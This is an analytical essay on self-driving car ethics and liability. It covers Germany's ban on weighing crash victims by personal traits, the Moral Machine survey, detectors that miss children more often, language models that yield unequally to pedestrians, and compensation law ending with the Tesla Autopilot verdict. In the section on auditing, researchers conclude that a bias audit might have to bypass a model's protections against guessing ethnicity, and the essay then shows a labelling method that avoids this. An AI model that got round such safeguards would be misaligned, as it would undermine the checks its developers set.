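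Now suppose the same move lowers the child's risk only from two to one and raises the cyclist's from one to three, so the total rises from three to four. If the injuries would be equally severe, the planner will move over only when it weights the child's risk more than twice as heavily as the cyclist's. Rule 9 and the act do not forbid this weighting, because they apply only once an accident is unavoidable. A manufacturer may therefore favour children in ordinary traffic but not in an unavoidable accident.

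### Equal dignity

The main argument for the ban is that all people have equal dignity, so nobody may treat one life as worth less than another. Kriebitz and colleagues trace the Commission's rules on dilemmas to the German Constitutional Court's positions on dignity, non-discrimination and equality before the law. Under the court's aircraft judgment, an 80-year-old grandmother has the same claim to protection as an eight-year-old girl, however few years the grandmother has left.

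Age is nevertheless the hardest case for this argument. The constitution's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination includes sex, race, origin and disability, but not age. Age also changes over everyone's life, while sex usually does not. If cars always spared the younger person, people would benefit from the policy when young and lose by it when old, so over a whole life it might treat everyone alike. A related idea in philosophy is the "fair innings" argument, which holds that someone who has lived 80 years has already had the years a child would lose by dying.

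One good reply is that people who are already old when the policy begins are disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it. Another is that if the child should be spared because she has more years ahead of her, the same reason counts against a young adult with a fatal illness or a disability that shortens life. A society that accepts the argument for age would need another reason to reject it for illness.

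### Personal data

A second argument for the ban is that, to weigh people by age or health, a car would have to assess everyone it passes, because it cannot predict which pedestrian will be involved in a crash. Almost none of these assessments would be used in a crash, but advertisers, insurers and the police could be interested in them. Cameras also cannot detect a heart condition, so a manufacturer that wanted to consider health would need data from phones or medical records.

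The Commission considered such dangers in its rules on connected traffic. Under Rule 13, central control of all vehicles is ethically questionable unless it can safely exclude "the total surveillance of road users". Rule 15 lets vehicle keepers and users decide whether to pass on their vehicle data. That does not help a pedestrian in front of the camera, because she is neither keeper nor user. A ban on using personal features in crash decisions protects her indirectly, because it removes one reason to collect them.

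However, this argument supports limits on storing and sharing data more than it supports a ban on recognition. Software in the car can recognise a child, slow the vehicle and delete the result a second later.

### Jaywalkers, helmets and frailty

The 2021 act does not define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or a law-abiding pedestrian may consider which of them is obeying the law. Kriebitz and colleagues question whether obeying the law is a characteristic comparable to age, gender or ethnicity.

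Crossing against a red light is conduct rather than a lasting trait, so the act's ban, on the ordinary meaning of its words, probably does not cover it. Rule 9 also lists only lasting features, and its protection of uninvolved people already depends partly on conduct. Even if the ban does not cover jaywalking, the car may not swerve into a law-abiding person standing on the pavement.

The case remains open when both are on the road. Many people would say that whoever caused the danger should bear it, and the Munich planner's deduction for responsible road users follows that idea. But in Germany a pedestrian who crosses on red usually pays a fine of five euros, or ten if it leads to an accident, so choosing her as the victim would impose a far heavier penalty without a hearing.

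The software would also have very little information about the jaywalker. The light may have failed, or she may be confused or running from an attacker. German civil law does not hold children under ten liable for damage they negligently cause in an accident with a motor vehicle. To assign responsibility fairly, the car would therefore have to estimate her age, which is the kind of classification the ban was meant to prevent.

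Lin has also used the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A planner that minimises injury hits the one with the helmet, who is then worse off for having taken precautions. The same problem arises with cyclists if, for example, the impact has a 20% chance of causing a severe head injury to the helmeted cyclist and a 40% chance for the other.

Critics also argue that people would stop wearing helmets, but this is unlikely if they understand the risks. Suppose a cyclist has a one-in-500 chance of an ordinary crash each year, and a helmet cuts her risk of severe injury in a crash from 40% to 20%. The helmet then has a one-in-2,500 chance each year of saving her from a severe injury. If the chance that a self-driving car will hit her because she wears a helmet is one in ten million a year, the helmet is 4,000 times as likely to prevent a severe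 injury as to make a car hit her. Choosing to hit cyclists because they wear helmets would be unfair even if they all kept wearing them.

A helmet is equipment, so it is even less clearly a personal characteristic than jaywalking. But if equipment does not count as one, software may also steer towards the larger of two cars because its passengers are better protected. The act leaves both choices to the manufacturer.

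Frailty is different because rule 9 names physical constitution. Suppose the same impact has a 40% chance of killing an 80-year-old man and a 10% chance of killing a 30-year-old man. If the car picks one of them at random, 100 such cases lead to 25 deaths on average. If it always hits the younger man, the average falls to 10 deaths, but younger men are hit in all 100 cases instead of about 50.

With this calculation, the car behaves exactly as if it had assumed the same injury for both men and given the older man's life four times the weight. A manufacturer might argue that the calculation weighs nobody because it changes only the injury estimate s and not the weight w. But a ban on weighting would achieve little if manufacturers could avoid it by moving the same factor elsewhere in the formula.

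The estimate also depends on what the software counts. If the younger man can expect another 50 years and the older man another eight, hitting the younger one would take away an average of 5 years of life and hitting the older one 3.2. A planner that counts deaths avoids hitting the older man, while one that counts years of life avoids hitting the younger. An instruction to "minimise harm" therefore includes a judgement about age even if no programmer writes one down. The Munich team avoided the problem by leaving age out of its harm model.

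### The Moral Machine and its critics

The largest survey on these questions is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors saw 13 accidents in a row, each with two possible outcomes, and chose who should die. The scenarios varied nine factors:

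- people or pets
- more or fewer victims
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- high or low social status
- pedestrians who cross legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

The team collected almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over all the other factors, the young were spared about three times out of four, a rate 49 percentage points higher than for the old. Preferences about gender and fitness were much weaker.

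The team compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which fell into three groups. The "Western" group included most of Europe and North America. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" group, which included Japan and Taiwan. The "Southern" group, mostly Latin American countries, had a stronger preference for sparing women and people of high status. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

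Awad and colleagues noted that the preference for sparing the young conflicts with rule 9. They warned that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect an outcry the first time a self-driving car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

The sample does not represent the world's population, because visitors chose to take part and many were young men with a university education. Romanova objects to the factors themselves, arguing that age and gender are categories that humans understand but that have no meaning for systems based on mathematical algorithms. This fairly describes detectors that only draw boxes around people, but recent models that combine vision and language readily guess age and gender.

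The most serious criticism is that the design forced respondents to choose a victim and did not let them answer that age should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), also in *Nature*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported several studies that offered equal treatment as an option. People overwhelmingly chose it and wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status.

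The two findings are compatible. Suppose 80% of people want cars to ignore age and 20% want them to spare the young. If equal treatment isn't an option, the 80% must still choose whom to sacrifice, and perhaps 70% of them will choose the older person. The young then survive in 76% of answers, about as often as in the Moral Machine, even though most respondents want cars to ignore age.

Bigman and Gray's equal-treatment option does not specify whom the car hits, so people can support it without picturing the result. Some might change their minds if they were told that the car would hit the child in half of all cases. Bigman and Gray's finding supports rule 9 as a principle, but it does not refute the warning about public anger after a crash.

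### Children whom the detector misses

A car can also treat people unequally without being programmed to. If its software detects children less reliably than adults, it puts children at greater risk before any planning software compares possible victims. Neither rule 9 nor the act forbids this, because failing to detect a child does not involve weighing her against anyone else.

Researchers measure the problem by the miss rate, the share of pedestrians in a set of images whom a detector fails to find. A pedestrian counts as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of real street scenes, recorded by day and by night. The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14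 percentage points. The gap between women and men was only 1.19 points.

Size explains much of the gap for children. A child 1.10 metres tall at 20 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres, and detectors miss small figures more often. Darkness widened the gap from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 points at night.

The first version of the paper reported that the detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones. The later version reports a gap of 0.44 points. Almost all of the gap in the first version came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points.

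The small gap in the later version does not prove equal treatment either. Only 789 of the 3,513 pedestrians with a skin tone label had dark skin. In a sample that size, random variation could hide a true gap of three or four percentage points for a detector that misses a third of all pedestrians. A small average gap across the eight detectors could also hide a large gap in the one a particular car uses.

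The detector with the smallest gap between groups is not always the best one. In the first version's figures, a detector called PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 17 points. Another, Faster R-CNN, missed 7% and 28%, a gap of 21 points. PRNet had the smaller gap but missed more than twice as many children. A regulator should therefore limit the miss rate for each group as well as the difference between groups.

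*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture instead of age or skin tone. The study ran eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight elbows. The side view matters most for safety, because that is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so accuracy and fairness need not conflict.

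Hidden legs and hips also raised the miss rate more than a hidden head or upper body did. This suggests a problem for wheelchair users, who are lower than most standing people and whose chairs may partly hide their legs. But neither team labelled wheelchair users, so neither reported a miss rate for them. Ordinary street images also include few wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in 500 used a wheelchair, the 20,115 people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age would include about 40 wheelchair users. A miss rate of one third, measured on 40 people, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

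More training images may not be enough. Jutta Treviranus, who researches inclusive design in Toronto, has described simulations with a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The driving models ran into her, and after training on more images of wheelchair users, they did so with greater confidence. Most of the wheelchair users in those images moved forwards, so the models had learned to expect her to do the same.

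A car can miss a pedestrian in one image and still avoid a crash, because it takes many images per second and often has radar or lidar as well. Misses in successive images are not independent, since a small figure in dark clothes is hard to see in all of them. If they were independent, a detector that overlooked 44% of children in single images would overlook a child in ten images in a row only about three times in 10,000. The studies therefore show which groups face a greater risk, but not how many more of them cars will hit.

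### Models that decide whether to stop

Some developers are experimenting with letting general-purpose language models decide what the car should do. These models can recognise a pedestrian and still treat her worse than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an American field study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. The team tested whether models had learned similar biases from human data.

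To test models that read text, the researchers wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian meant to cross. They made copies that differed only in a stated feature, such as gender, religion or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender, in 61% when it described a woman, and in only 10% when it described the pedestrian as "paralysed". Llama-3.1 chose to stop in almost every scene, but the share was lower, at 95%, for a paralysed pedestrian. GPT-4o, a larger and older model from OpenAI, showed only small differences.

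The result for paralysed people may partly come from a model's mistaken inference that such a person cannot be walking into the road. That error would still put the pedestrian at risk.

The team also tested models that look at images. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as having very dark skin. The rates were low for everyone, even though the model's earlier output indicated that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop, so the model is unfit to drive regardless of the disparity. The experiments used single images and mostly small models, so they do not show how any robotaxi on the road behaves.

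A manufacturer cannot satisfy the ban just by leaving age and gender out of its instructions. When the researchers asked a model to describe the scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender unprompted 258 times in 3,346 descriptions. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering out such details before the driving model receives the description. On average, the models stopped more often when they had no information about who the pedestrian was. But a filter that also removed the word "child" would take away a good reason to slow down.

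### Testing without telling the car

Testing whether a detector misses dark-skinned people more often requires someone to record who in the test images has dark skin. This is the same classification that the ban is meant to keep out of the vehicle's crash decisions. Yoldas and colleagues ran into this difficulty in an image test that relied on each model's own guesses about people's gender and ethnicity. They had to leave out GPT-4o because its protections prevented it from guessing either. They concluded that an audit might have to bypass such protections.

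A separate test set avoids this. The tester gives the labels to the people who evaluate the software, never to the software itself:

1. The tester collects street images that the developer did not use for training.
2. Two people label each pedestrian independently, and a third helps to settle disagreements. Li and colleagues labelled age and gender in this way.
3. The detector processes the images without the labels and returns only its boxes.
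4. The tester matches the boxes with the labels, calculates a miss rate for each group and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

With human labels, GPT-4o could also have been tested despite its refusal to describe people, because it would only have had to answer whether the car should stop. Human labels would also correct a weakness in the image results, which compare people by how the model classified them rather than by their actual characteristics.

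For rare groups, a tester can use simulation to place a wheelchair user and a walking pedestrian in exactly the same scene, so nobody has to label a real person. But a detector may react differently to artificial images, which is why Li and colleagues chose real ones.

In Germany, data from vehicles in service cannot replace such tests. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store, including position, speed and weather, and requires storage after accidents and near-accidents. The list includes neither camera images nor descriptions of the people outside. This omission protects pedestrians' privacy but prevents anyone from using the required data to find out whether near-accidents involve children or wheelchair users unusually often.

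A labelled test set creates privacy risks because it contains pictures of real people sorted by skin tone or disability. An independent body could hold the set and give manufacturers only the results, which would also stop them from training their software on it. For self-learning systems, Rule 18 recommends a central catalogue of traffic scenarios "at a neutral body" as a basis for common standards and acceptance tests. The same body could also keep the labelled images.

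## What it means to hold the manufacturer responsible

If a self-driving car fails to detect a child and hits her, Dobrindt's third rule makes the manufacturer liable. Lawyers normally take this to mean that the company must pay compensation. Other people may take it to mean that the company deserves moral blame, that someone there should go to prison, or that the company must repair the software before another car fails in the same way.

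After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the company and its test driver faced different consequences. Uber soon settled with members of the victim's family. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture.

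| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Whether someone acted wrongly and could have known better | Criticism, loss of trust |
| Criminal guilt | An offence committed intentionally or negligently | Prison or a fine |
| Duty to compensate | Fault, a defect or merely having caused the harm, depending on the law | Payment to the victim |
| Duty to keep the product safe | Making or operating the product, even if nobody has been hurt yet | Monitoring, warnings, updates, recalls |

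German criminal law punishes only individuals, although authorities can fine a company. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes criminal liability for defective products as well established but notes that nobody has clarified how it applies to automated driving. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers who had kept selling a leather spray after learning that it made users ill. Prosecutors would likewise have to show that a particular person at a car company knew or should have known of a dangerous fault and failed to act. That is difficult when hundreds of engineers at several suppliers have worked on the software.

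### Dobrindt's condition

Dobrindt's third rule applied only if the driver had used the autopilot correctly. In that case, he told *Bild*, a change in the law would make the manufacturer liable instead of the driver, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Transport ministry commission to determine ethical principles of automated driving* (2018). He was talking about compensation, and mainly about ensuring that drivers would not have to pay it.

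Who is liable depends largely on the word "correctly" in Dobrindt's condition. If a Level 3 car hits a stationary van on a motorway while the driver is reading his email, as the law allows, and the car never asked him to take over, the manufacturer is liable. If he had fallen asleep and missed a request to take over, it is not. The people in the van are hurt just as badly in both cases. The driver's conduct is a sensible basis for dividing the cost between him and the manufacturer, but a poor one for deciding whether the victims are compensated at all. Dobrindt's condition would also reward manufacturers for writing instructions so strict that hardly any drivers follow them.

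As CMS explains, liability after the 2017 amendment still largely follows the general rules for road accidents. The amendment did not make the manufacturer liable in place of the driver. Its main change was to double the maximum that the keeper, the person who has the use and control of the vehicle, may have to pay without being at fault.

### Rules 10 and 11 and the airbag comparison

The Ethics Commission spread responsibility more widely than Dobrindt did, since rule 10 also names operators and public authorities. The rule requires legislators and courts to reflect the shift of responsibility away from the motorist, but it does not set each party's share. For connected traffic, BMVI lists ten components and the parties responsible for each, including garages, mobile network operators and map suppliers.

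The commentary clarifies some limits of the manufacturer's responsibility. If a car takes a bend too fast because a map bought from a supplier contains the wrong speed limit, the manufacturer is responsible, since it answers for the content and quality of the safety data it uses. If correct data never arrived because the network failed, the telecommunications company could be responsible. But the manufacturer would still have to explain why its car depended on the connection, because BMVI also recommends considering vehicles that stay safe without one.

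Rule 11 applies ordinary product liability principles to damage caused by activated driving systems. Under the rule, these principles entail duties to monitor systems already on the road and make reasonable improvements. German courts already require manufacturers to monitor their products, but have been more cautious about requiring repairs. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer of nursing beds with a safety problem did not generally have to refit them at its own expense if it protected users in another way, such as by warning them.

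A warning is less useful for a driving system because the owner cannot correct the software and a pedestrian never receives the warning. An update over the mobile network also costs far less per vehicle than refitting a bed, so more improvements count as reasonable. BMVI suggests that a car should disable an automated function if a critical update is missing.

Under the Commission's airbag comparison, a manufacturer escapes liability for a death only if it has done everything "that might be reasonably expected" to minimise the risk. This standard can be demanding. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a BMW driver who suffered a stroke after his side airbags went off on uneven ground. The court held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible and reasonable, even if the rest of the industry does less. If a danger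 remains, the manufacturer must consider whether it may sell the product and, if so, warn its users.

The comparison is incomplete, however, because it covers only design faults. Under Germany's Product Liability Act of 1989, a manufacturer is also liable for a flaw in a single item, such as a badly soldered sensor in one airbag out of a million, however careful its quality control was. The same principle would apply to a faulty lidar unit in one car. A software error is normally a design fault, because every car of a model runs the same software.

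Airbags protect the same people they occasionally injure, whereas a pedestrian gains little from a particular car being automated and cannot refuse the risk. If nobody else paid, an injured pedestrian would bear the cost of an accident that a careful manufacturer could not prevent. The Commission's position is acceptable in Germany largely because someone else pays in such cases.

### A German claim from crash to payment

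Suppose a municipal transport company's driverless shuttle turns across a cycle path and severely injures a cyclist. Her losses come to €1.2 million. She was riding at night without lights, and a court would hold her a quarter responsible.

1. She claims against the transport company as keeper. She must prove her losses and show that the operation of the shuttle caused them, but she need not prove a defect or negligence. The keeper can escape liability altogether only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside, and a software failure is not one.
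2. She can demand payment directly from the keeper's insurer, which pays €900,000 after deducting her share.
3. The insurer examines the data that the keeper must store, to find out what the driving system did and whether the technical supervisor intervened. The supervisor does not count as a driver and is liable only for negligence.
4. By paying, the insurer takes over the keeper's claims against anyone else who is responsible. If it wants money from the manufacturer, it must prove that the shuttle had a defect and that the defect caused the crash.
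5. The two companies settle, or a court divides the cost. If the manufacturer's share is two thirds, it repays €600,000. The other €300,000 stays with the insurer, which recovers it from its customers' premiums.

If a Level 3 car had caused the injury, the cyclist could also have claimed against its driver. The law presumes that a driver was negligent, but he can rebut the presumption by showing that he used the system as intended and remained ready to take over.

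The keeper's liability without fault is limited to a total of €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage per crash. If the shuttle drove into a crowd and caused injuries costing €14 million, each victim would receive about 71% of her loss. To recover the rest, she would have to prove negligence, to which the cap does not apply, or claim against the manufacturer for a defective product. Someone injured in her own car may need to claim against the manufacturer from the start, since she cannot claim against herself as keeper.

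German law protects most victims from a technical dispute with the manufacturer, but it also makes it easy for manufacturers to avoid paying. If the damage is €5,000 and an expert report on the software costs €40,000, no sensible insurer will pursue the claim, and keepers will pay for the fault through their premiums. An insurer with hundreds of similar cases has a better reason to investigate, particularly if the same error appears in the stored data for all of them.

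### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that manufacturers can answer for what a learning machine does, however good the evidence is. Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* in 2007. Applied to cars, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour.
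2. A learning system follows patterns that it has extracted from data. Nobody wrote them, and nobody can foresee what they will lead to in every situation.
3. The manufacturer therefore lacks the necessary control over some crashes, and so does a passenger who is not driving.
4. The car cannot be responsible either, because it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.
5. Nobody is responsible for these crashes.

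Matthias concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

The first premise requires too much foresight. A manufacturer whose tests suggest two deaths per billion kilometres, and whose cars drive three billion kilometres a year, can expect about six deaths a year. It does not know where they will happen, but it has knowingly decided to impose the risk. That makes it answerable for the decision, though not necessarily blameworthy. If human drivers would have killed 15 people over the same distance, selling the cars may have been right. There may be nobody to blame for the six deaths, just as nobody is to blame when a healthy driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and crashes.

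The Ethics Commission tried to limit the unpredictability described in the second premise. BMVI distinguishes systems that learn during development from those that keep learning on the road, and in 2017 it considered learning on the road conceivable only for functions not directly relevant to safety. A manufacturer can test a network that no longer changes, which weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because the network may still fail in a scene unlike any in the tests.

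Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (who addressed the Commission in 2017 as an outside expert on dilemmas) examined users' responsibility in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). If users had a duty to watch the road, there would be a person to hold responsible, but they thought it unfair to blame someone for a death he had no real chance of preventing. They also rejected making the owner of a car that kills someone bear the whole cost, because every other owner took the same risk and was merely luckier.

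One proposal would instead make users share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million cars cause 200 serious crashes a year at €1.5 million each, every owner would pay €300 a year, instead of 200 owners paying €1.5 million each. Victims would receive compensation, but nobody would be to blame.

In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that self-driving cars do not act independently. People set their goals, supervise them and can update them, so those people are responsible for what the cars do. This argument fits a robotaxi company that monitors its fleet all day better than a manufacturer that has stopped supporting an old private car. John Danaher, a legal scholar, had warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people who have lost a relative often want to see someone punished but may find no one who deserves it.

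The argument is a stronger objection to moral blame and criminal guilt than to compensation, because legislators can require payment from someone who did nothing wrong. According to the recitals of the new EU directive on product liability, which address Matthias's argument almost directly, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

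### What a victim must prove

Outside Germany, too, it matters whether the victim's claim is based on the accident or on the product. If proving the accident is enough, she doesn't need an expert on neural networks.

| Law | Who owes compensation | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | The manufacturer | Damage, a defect and the link between them, with help from presumptions |
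| United Kingdom | The vehicle's insurer | That the car was driving itself and caused the damage |
| China | The compulsory insurer, then the vehicle's side; under the draft law, the carmaker while Level 3 is on | The accident and the damage; under the draft, probably also that Level 3 was on |
| Florida | The driver and the manufacturer, each for their own share | Against the manufacturer: a defect or inadequate warning that was a substantial cause |

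The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A car sold before then remains under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030, though an update that substantially modifies the car may make it count as a new product.

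A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which can include misuse, and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. The claimant still has to prove her case, but several provisions help her:

- Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
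- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely.

A car that drives into a wall on a clear day has obviously malfunctioned, but a malfunction may not be obvious when a car hits a cyclist at dusk. The cyclist would need the car's records, so the rule on disclosure would help her most. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless national law excludes that defence.

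However, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software under its control or a missing safety update. Under the directive, it can therefore owe compensation for breaching part of the duty in rule 11. The directive also abolishes the national caps on liability that the old rules allowed, such as Germany's €85 million limit for personal injury from the same defect.

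Germany needs its own statute to apply the directive, and the government has proposed one in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Parliament gave the bill a first reading on 4 March 2026, and it is due to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Keeper liability will continue alongside the new law, so the new presumptions may more often help insurers seeking reimbursement than injured people.

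In the United Kingdom, compensating victims is separate from regulating manufacturers. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever is responsible, including the manufacturer. It can also recover money from an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

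The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, to ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. A company that withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false information commits an offence, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Although the company can be prosecuted, the victim deals with an insurer. In 2025 the government said it would implement the act in full in the second half of 2027.

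China's draft traffic law comes closer to Dobrindt's promise. Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that the draft would apparently make the carmaker responsible for traffic violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is on. Including violations goes beyond compensation, because someone must also answer to the police for speeding. Under the existing traffic law, the compulsory insurer pays first, and the vehicle's side owes an injured pedestrian at least part of the rest even if the driver was not at fault. If the draft becomes law, the most important evidence will be the record of whether the system was on, and the carmaker is likely to hold it.

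### The Benavides case

In the United States, compensation depends mainly on state law. The most prominent verdict against a manufacturer concerns Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 assistance system, so the human was legally the driver throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along an unlit country road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

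The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, yet it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

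The evidence against Tesla concerned what it had allowed McGee to do. The owner's manual restricted the steering function to motorways and similar roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using it. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

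Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to prove that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of their injuries. A product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported, but let the jury consider defective design and failure to warn. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. She had never accepted Tesla's warnings or chosen to use Autopilot.

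The two sides disagreed about what other cars could do in 2019. Tesla's expert had driven a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo towards parked vehicles to show that no car's emergency braking would have prevented the crash. The judge excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph as too different from the accident, but admitted those at night and at about 60 mph. The plaintiffs replied that Cadillac's assistance system already worked only on the roads it was designed for. Both claims could be true, because a car can keep its steering assistance off even if it cannot stop for an obstacle.

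In August 2025 the jury attributed 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the suffering of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's share of that as $19.5 million, plus $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Under Dobrindt's condition, McGee's misuse would have freed Tesla from liability. Under Florida law, liability depended instead on whether Tesla should have foreseen the misuse, which was predictable after 23 lockouts.

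The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems failed in committee in March, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

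### Whether liability makes cars safer

The case for manufacturer liability is that manufacturers can prevent accidents that no individual driver can. Suppose a better driver monitor costs €20 per car, or €20 million for a million cars, and prevents ten injuries with damages of €3 million each. A manufacturer that pays all the damages saves €30 million by fitting the monitor. One that pays only a third, as Tesla did before punitive damages, saves €10 million and has a financial reason to leave it out. German insurers' reluctance to pursue small claims weakens the incentive to prevent accidents in the same way.

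Punitive damages can make up the difference, but their size is hard to predict. Tesla's total of $243 million is almost twice the entire loss, which was about $129 million including McGee's share. That total might be about right if half of all similar victims never recover anything, but it would be excessive if nearly all of them recover damages.

Business and insurance associations argue the opposite in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. They call the verdict an "innovation tax" because, they say, it makes a company that offers one new safety feature liable for not offering others, so the company will offer none. They add that safety features have risks of their own. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

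These associations have an interest in lower damages, but their point about braking is sound. It applies less to the other two features the plaintiffs wanted, a camera that monitors the driver and a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, because neither makes the car brake suddenly. A block could lead to more deaths only if inattentive drivers are safer on such roads with Autopilot than without it, and Tesla would have to show that they are.

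Delay is a more serious concern for driving systems that really are safer than people. If human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain roads and driving systems would kill 40, each year of delay means 60 more deaths. Yet the manufacturer may consider only what it would newly owe, which at €3 million per death is €120 million a year, whereas drivers' insurers had paid for most of the 100 deaths. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore opposed liability heavy enough to prevent safer cars from being introduced, though they did not want to free manufacturers from it altogether.

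The manufacturer can recover the €120 million by charging more for its cars if its customers' insurance premiums fall by more than that. A robotaxi company that develops its own cars does not need to negotiate, because it saves on insurance and pays the damages itself. Some manufacturers have considered the risk affordable. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode.

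American vaccine policy shows the risk of relying on such promises. After many lawsuits in the early 1980s, several manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines. In response, Congress created a fund in 1986, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund for self-driving cars, which would resemble Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal, would protect victims and keep manufacturers in the market. But regulators would have to push manufacturers to improve, because lawsuits no longer would.

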